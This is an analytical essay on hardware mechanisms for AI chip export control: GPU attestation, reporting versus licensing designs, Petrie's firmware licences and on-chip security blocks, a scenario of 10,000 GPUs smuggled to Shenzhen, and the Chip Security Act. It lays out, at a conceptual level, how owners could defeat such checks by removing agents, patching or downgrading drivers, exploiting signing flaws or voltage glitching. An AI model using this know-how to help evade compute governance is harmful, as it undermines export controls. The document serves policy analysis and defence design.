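Someone has to maintain the list of approved measurements. Suppose a regulator supports three versions of Linux, each with a new kernel every month, and ten releases of Nvidia's driver a year. Nvidia's kernel module has to match the kernel, so there are 360 combinations a year. Modules that owners build themselves add to the total, because two builds of the same source code can have different hashes.

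Calculating the expected values in advance is possible but awkward. For AMD's processors, the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists a public tool for this. In its Intel tests, CENSUS could reproduce the measurement of Google's virtual startup firmware, but Google doesn't publish that firmware's source code. The register for firmware settings was harder to predict, and Intel provided no way to reproduce the measurement of the TDX software. CENSUS also had to use the driver version in the deployment guide because a newer one crashed the virtual machine.

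Manifold avoids most of this work by giving every provider the same disk image. A regulator could do the same and approve a handful of images a year, but owners would have good reasons to object. They would have to wait for approval before patching a newly discovered kernel flaw, and they couldn't log in as administrators to find out why a training run had failed. A company might also suspect that whoever built the image could copy its models.

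Relying on a remote service creates further problems. Manifold ties each virtual machine to the provider's internet address, so the machine becomes permanently inaccessible if that address changes. A machine may also be unable to start if the key server is unreachable. A provider with a few spare GPUs may accept these risks, but a company training a model on thousands of GPUs probably would not.

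Some existing servers can't use confidential machines for this purpose. Nvidia's confidential mode requires a processor with TDX or AMD's equivalent. On Hopper, Nvidia supports several GPUs in one confidential machine only on air-cooled systems with eight GPUs, and all eight must be assigned to that machine.

A check in GSP-RM, which the GPU's own report covers, would avoid most of this work.

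## What happens when a check is removed: reporting designs and licensing designs

A check in GSP-RM is hard to edit, but an owner may not need to edit it, depending on what the GPU does when the check stops producing output.

Under a reporting design, the GPU keeps computing when the check is removed, so the owner needs to attack the firmware only if he also wants the regulator to keep receiving good reports. A licensing design requires him to defeat the firmware before he can compute at all.

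*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels of attacker from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues. Minimal attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. Covert attackers spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery, while open attackers spend a lot and don't care who finds out. In a reporting design, missing reports expose the owner, so the design can restrain anyone who fears discovery but does little to restrain an open attacker. A licensing design doesn't depend on the owner fearing discovery, but when it goes wrong, it stops honest customers' GPUs too.

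### Petrie's firmware licence

Petrie's 2024 licensing scheme gives each chip a limited amount of computing at a time. A licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains the number of the chip it is for, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock). Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second.

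After secure boot, the chip does the following:

1. It looks in its own memory for a licence. The chip number must match its own, the licence number must be higher than any it has already used, and the allowance must be sensible (not negative, for example). The signature must fit the regulator's public key, which is part of the signed firmware.
2. If it finds no valid licence, it sends an error message and refuses to compute.
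3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It counts the meter down as it works. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

A chip that loses power loses its unused allowance. To keep it, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but that the owner can't restore to an earlier state.

The record of used licences needs the same protection, so Petrie suggests keeping it in spare fuses. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and burnt one for each six-day licence, the fuses would run out in under two years. To last five years, each licence would have to run for about 18 days, which would let a thief or smuggler use the chip for longer before it halted. Alternatively, each time the chip starts, it could send the regulator a request containing a random number and accept only a signed reply to that request. This needs no permanent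 record, but the chip can't restart until the reply arrives.

Petrie considers firmware verification with rollback protection essential. He also considers memory that the owner can't alter essential, unless the chip requests permission at every start. He gives medium importance to attestation of the version floor and licence use, duplicate meters, and packaging that shows or resists tampering.

He also lists eight kinds of attack:

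| Attack | Petrie's defence |
|---|---|
| Run edited or older firmware | Secure boot and rollback protection |
| Use one licence repeatedly | Record used licence numbers in fuses, or request permission at each start |
| Use one licence on many chips | Give each chip a number that the owner can't change |
| Tamper with the usage meter | Compare several meters and cancel the allowance if they disagree |
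| Run work that avoids the usage check | Tie the check to operations that happen often and are hard to disable |
| Disable the halt | Depends on how the chip implements it |
| Steal the regulator's signing key | Require several regulators to sign each licence |
| Stockpile licences | Demand proof that the chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more |

The defences against owners avoiding the check or disabling the halt are the vaguest, because they depend on chip details that manufacturers don't publish. Requiring several regulators' signatures gives no protection if someone steals the manufacturer's key, because an owner with Nvidia's firmware key, for example, could sign firmware that never checks for a licence.

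Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He expects it to be simpler than the cryptocurrency-mining limits that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. That should make it easier to build, but people repeatedly cracked the mining limiter on the RTX 3060.

### Other ways to meter and restrict a chip

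O'Gara and colleagues divide licensing into the licence, the meter and the "throttling action", which is whatever the chip does without a licence. Petrie's version stops everything, but a chip could instead slow down or lose one ability. For example, it could meter and restrict its data exchange with other chips, which large training runs need. An honest customer whose licence arrived late could then keep running small jobs, but so could a smuggler, and the chip would need a more complicated check.

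Other possible meters measure arithmetic operations, memory transfers or energy use. Using several of these would make it harder to defeat the check by tampering with one. Some chip features are already licensed commercially through schemes such as Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions. But O'Gara and colleagues leave open the question of how far existing secure boot technology can protect a governance licence from the chip's owner.

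### Moving 10,000 GPUs to a forbidden country

Suppose a company legally imports 10,000 Blackwell GPUs into Malaysia, then ships them to Shenzhen. The comparison below rests on these assumptions, which do not describe any existing product:

- In the reporting design, an agent sends Nvidia a signed firmware report every day and passes on the GPU's signed reply to a timed message from a landmark server.
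- In the licensing design, GSP-RM enforces Petrie's scheme with six-day licences. Nvidia delivers the licences, and the regulator signs one only if the GPU has recently passed a location check.
- The GPUs can't compute without GSP-RM, and the owner has no spare licences.

| Tampering | Design | What Nvidia sees | What still runs | Does the effort grow with the number of GPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
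| Removed agent | Reporting | Silence | All 10,000 | Barely |
| Removed agent | Licensing | No licence requests | None | The attack fails |
| Patched driver | Reporting | Silence, or replies that arrive too late | All 10,000 | Barely |
| Patched driver | Licensing | No requests, or requests that the regulator refuses | None | The attack fails |
| Older signed firmware | Reporting | Silence, or a genuine report naming an old version | All 10,000 | Barely |
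| Older signed firmware | Licensing, without a version floor | No licence requests | All 10,000 | Barely |
| Older signed firmware | Licensing, with a floor that blocks it | No licence requests | None | The attack fails |
| Signing flaw | Reporting | Good reports, if the owner can also extract the identity keys | All 10,000 | Barely for a software attack; in proportion for a hardware attack |
| Signing flaw | Licensing | No licence requests | All 10,000 | Barely for a software attack; in proportion for a hardware attack |

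Removing the agent takes one command, which the owner can send to every server at once. Nvidia would learn within a day that something was wrong, but it couldn't stop the GPUs. Under the licensing design, the owner has to switch the GPUs off to ship them, which erases their allowances. They won't work when he plugs them in again, even if he hasn't touched any software.

The patched driver fails to produce a good report only because the assumed check uses a signed, timed reply. With the compute zones described in the Fleet Intelligence user guide, the owner wouldn't need a patch, because he could leave the zone set to Kuala Lumpur and Nvidia would see 10,000 healthy GPUs in Malaysia. The licensing result also depends on where the check runs. If Nvidia put the check in the kernel driver, one patch would unlock all 10,000 GPUs.

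Downgrading the driver adds little for an owner who can already uninstall the agent. Under a licensing design, it may be the easiest attack that works. The owner finds one driver release that predates the licence check and copies it to every server. This unlocks either all the GPUs or none, depending on whether the version floor (the oldest release the GPUs accept) excludes that driver.

A signing flaw lets the owner run his own firmware, but it doesn't let a GPU in Shenzhen answer a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur any faster. To fake the location, he also has to extract the GPUs' identity keys and load them onto a computer near that server. With the same flaw, getting around the licence is easier than forging a full set of good reports, because he only has to write firmware that skips the meter.

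If the attack needs no access to the hardware, the owner can develop it once and automate it. A hardware attack takes work on every GPU, but that may not be enough to deter tampering with a valuable shipment. Buhren and Krachenfels reported that preparing an AMD server for voltage glitching takes up to four hours. If each GPU took a technician that long, 10,000 GPUs would take 40,000 hours, or 20 people working for a year. At an assumed $50,000 per person, the labour would cost $1 million.

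The GPUs would be worth hundreds of times more. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of the bill, estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. At that price, 10,000 chips would be worth roughly $360 million to $500 million.

Petrie argues that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to apply reliably to thousands of chips. His point about reliability is stronger than his point about expense, because the AMD attack needed only cheap parts but had to be repeated at every restart. Nobody has publicly shown that such an attack works on a Blackwell GPU.

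### Thousands of checks inside one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each future chip. Each block would perform a simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or sending data left or right, but only while it has permission.

A block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, then lowers it by one for each operation. The operation stops when the allowance reaches zero. An old licence doesn't work because it contains the wrong random number.

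A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The firmware licence has a single point of failure, the signature check. An owner who gets one altered program past it controls the whole chip. The blocks make their decision without relying on firmware. A processor on the chip may carry their messages, but an owner who rewrites its firmware can only withhold or corrupt those messages, and the blocks will then stop. A signing flaw would therefore not unlock the 10,000 GPUs, as long as every useful route through the chip passes through the blocks. Petrie recommends auditing the layout for routes that don't.

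Physical attacks also become much harder. Suppose a voltage glitch gets past a given block once in 1,000 attempts, which is close to the success rates in the AMD experiment. If two blocks respond independently, a single glitch gets past both once in a million attempts. The attacker could attack the blocks one at a time, but getting past 10,000 blocks would take about 10 million attempts. At the AMD experiment's rate of 1,100 attempts an hour, this would take more than a year for one GPU. Any attempt that made the chip restart would also reset every allowance to zero.

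This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently, but a disturbance to a shared power supply might make several fail together. Petrie suggests randomising when each block runs its checks so that one glitch can't hit them all at the right moment. Identical blocks would also share any design mistake, so he proposes mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. Anyone who stole the authorising key could still unlock every chip that accepts it. To address this, Petrie proposes dividing control of the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

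Because the blocks are part of the circuit, Nvidia couldn't add them to GPUs it has already made. Petrie expects a new design to take years to reach the market and longer to replace older chips. His paper describes a design rather than a working chip, and he acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use.

### Kill switches and new vulnerabilities

Nvidia has publicly rejected any mechanism that would let someone else disable its chips. In August 2025 it argued that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", only vulnerabilities that need to be eliminated, according to the Taipei Times (2025). According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), a repost that summarises reporting by Semafor, former congressional staffers also recalled Nvidia objecting that location tracking would be easy to spoof, and its lobbyists warning that tracking would create cyber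 vulnerabilities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the same concern about mandatory mechanisms.

The objection is strongest against licensing. In both of Petrie's designs, the chip stops when no new permission arrives, so whoever controls the licences can shut down a customer's data centre by refusing to renew them, without a backdoor or a remote "off" command. Petrie also warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the authorising keys in the 2025 design would permanently disable all the chips. He recommends keeping backups in several places and issuing licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't immediately stop anyone's work. These measures reduce a danger that doesn't exist for chips that need no licence.

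A reporting design adds less risk because a failed check doesn't stop the GPU, though any new code that handles outside messages can contain a bug. The Action Fund argues that location checks could use the channels that already carry attestation, and that the software could not read a customer's data or interfere with its work. Nvidia has weakened its objection by requiring some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in December that Huang had softened his opposition to laws against chip diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*.

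The Action Fund responds to the fear of backdoors by describing the location software as transparent and "controlled by the chip's owner". That should reassure an honest customer, but it makes enforcement harder because a smuggler who controls the software can remove it.

Supporters can reply that an imperfect check can still deter large diversions. Petrie argues this for firmware licensing, which he thinks could make workarounds unreliable or very expensive even though it isn't fully secure. The argument is persuasive when smugglers have no firmware specialists, but much less so once someone sells a working software attack.

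How well a reporting design works as a deterrent depends on how many GPUs stop reporting and how the regulator responds. If ten GPUs stop reporting, the owner can blame a broken cable, but 10,000 are harder to explain. Nvidia could stop further sales to the buyer and alert investigators within days. The check would deter very little if nobody acted on the missing reports, or if the same people bought the next shipment through a new shell company.

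### What the Act says and what Foster wants to add

Huizenga (2026) offered a version of the Chip Security Act in June as an amendment to the House defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*), though the final wording may differ. Under this version, nothing in the Act may be construed to direct the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.

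Under this clause, the Act does not order Commerce to impose a kill switch. The clause does not prohibit Nvidia from adding one voluntarily, and another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. The Action Fund's claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches therefore goes further than the wording. A similar clause covers location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so the Act would not direct Commerce to require anything like Petrie's security blocks for that purpose.

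The Act therefore points towards a reporting design, in which a diverted GPU keeps running. But Huizenga's text only provides that Commerce's rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks and tampering. If Commerce left that duty out, an owner could disable a check without the Act requiring anyone to tell the government. The text does require Commerce, when it later considers stronger mechanisms, to estimate the cost of defeating them at scale. Cost at scale is the right measure for a shipment of 10,000 GPUs, since an expensive attack on one chip may cost almost nothing to repeat.

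Foster has wanted a licensing design from the start. In 2025 he planned a bill that would track chips and prevent them from booting without a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Act he now co-sponsors covers only tracking, and the bill he plans for 2027 would cover licensing.

Published accounts of that bill, such as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), don't specify what the chip would connect to after verifying its licence, or how often it would need a new one. If a GPU needed a licence only to join the internet, its owner could train models on a private network without one. A GPU licensed in Malaysia would keep working after being moved to Shenzhen if its licence never expired.

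Foster would also have to decide whether to cover GPUs that customers already own. Petrie suggests requiring the firmware update for future purchases or warranty coverage. This could persuade a cloud company that plans to buy more GPUs, but someone in Shenzhen who bought smuggled GPUs probably has no warranty to lose.
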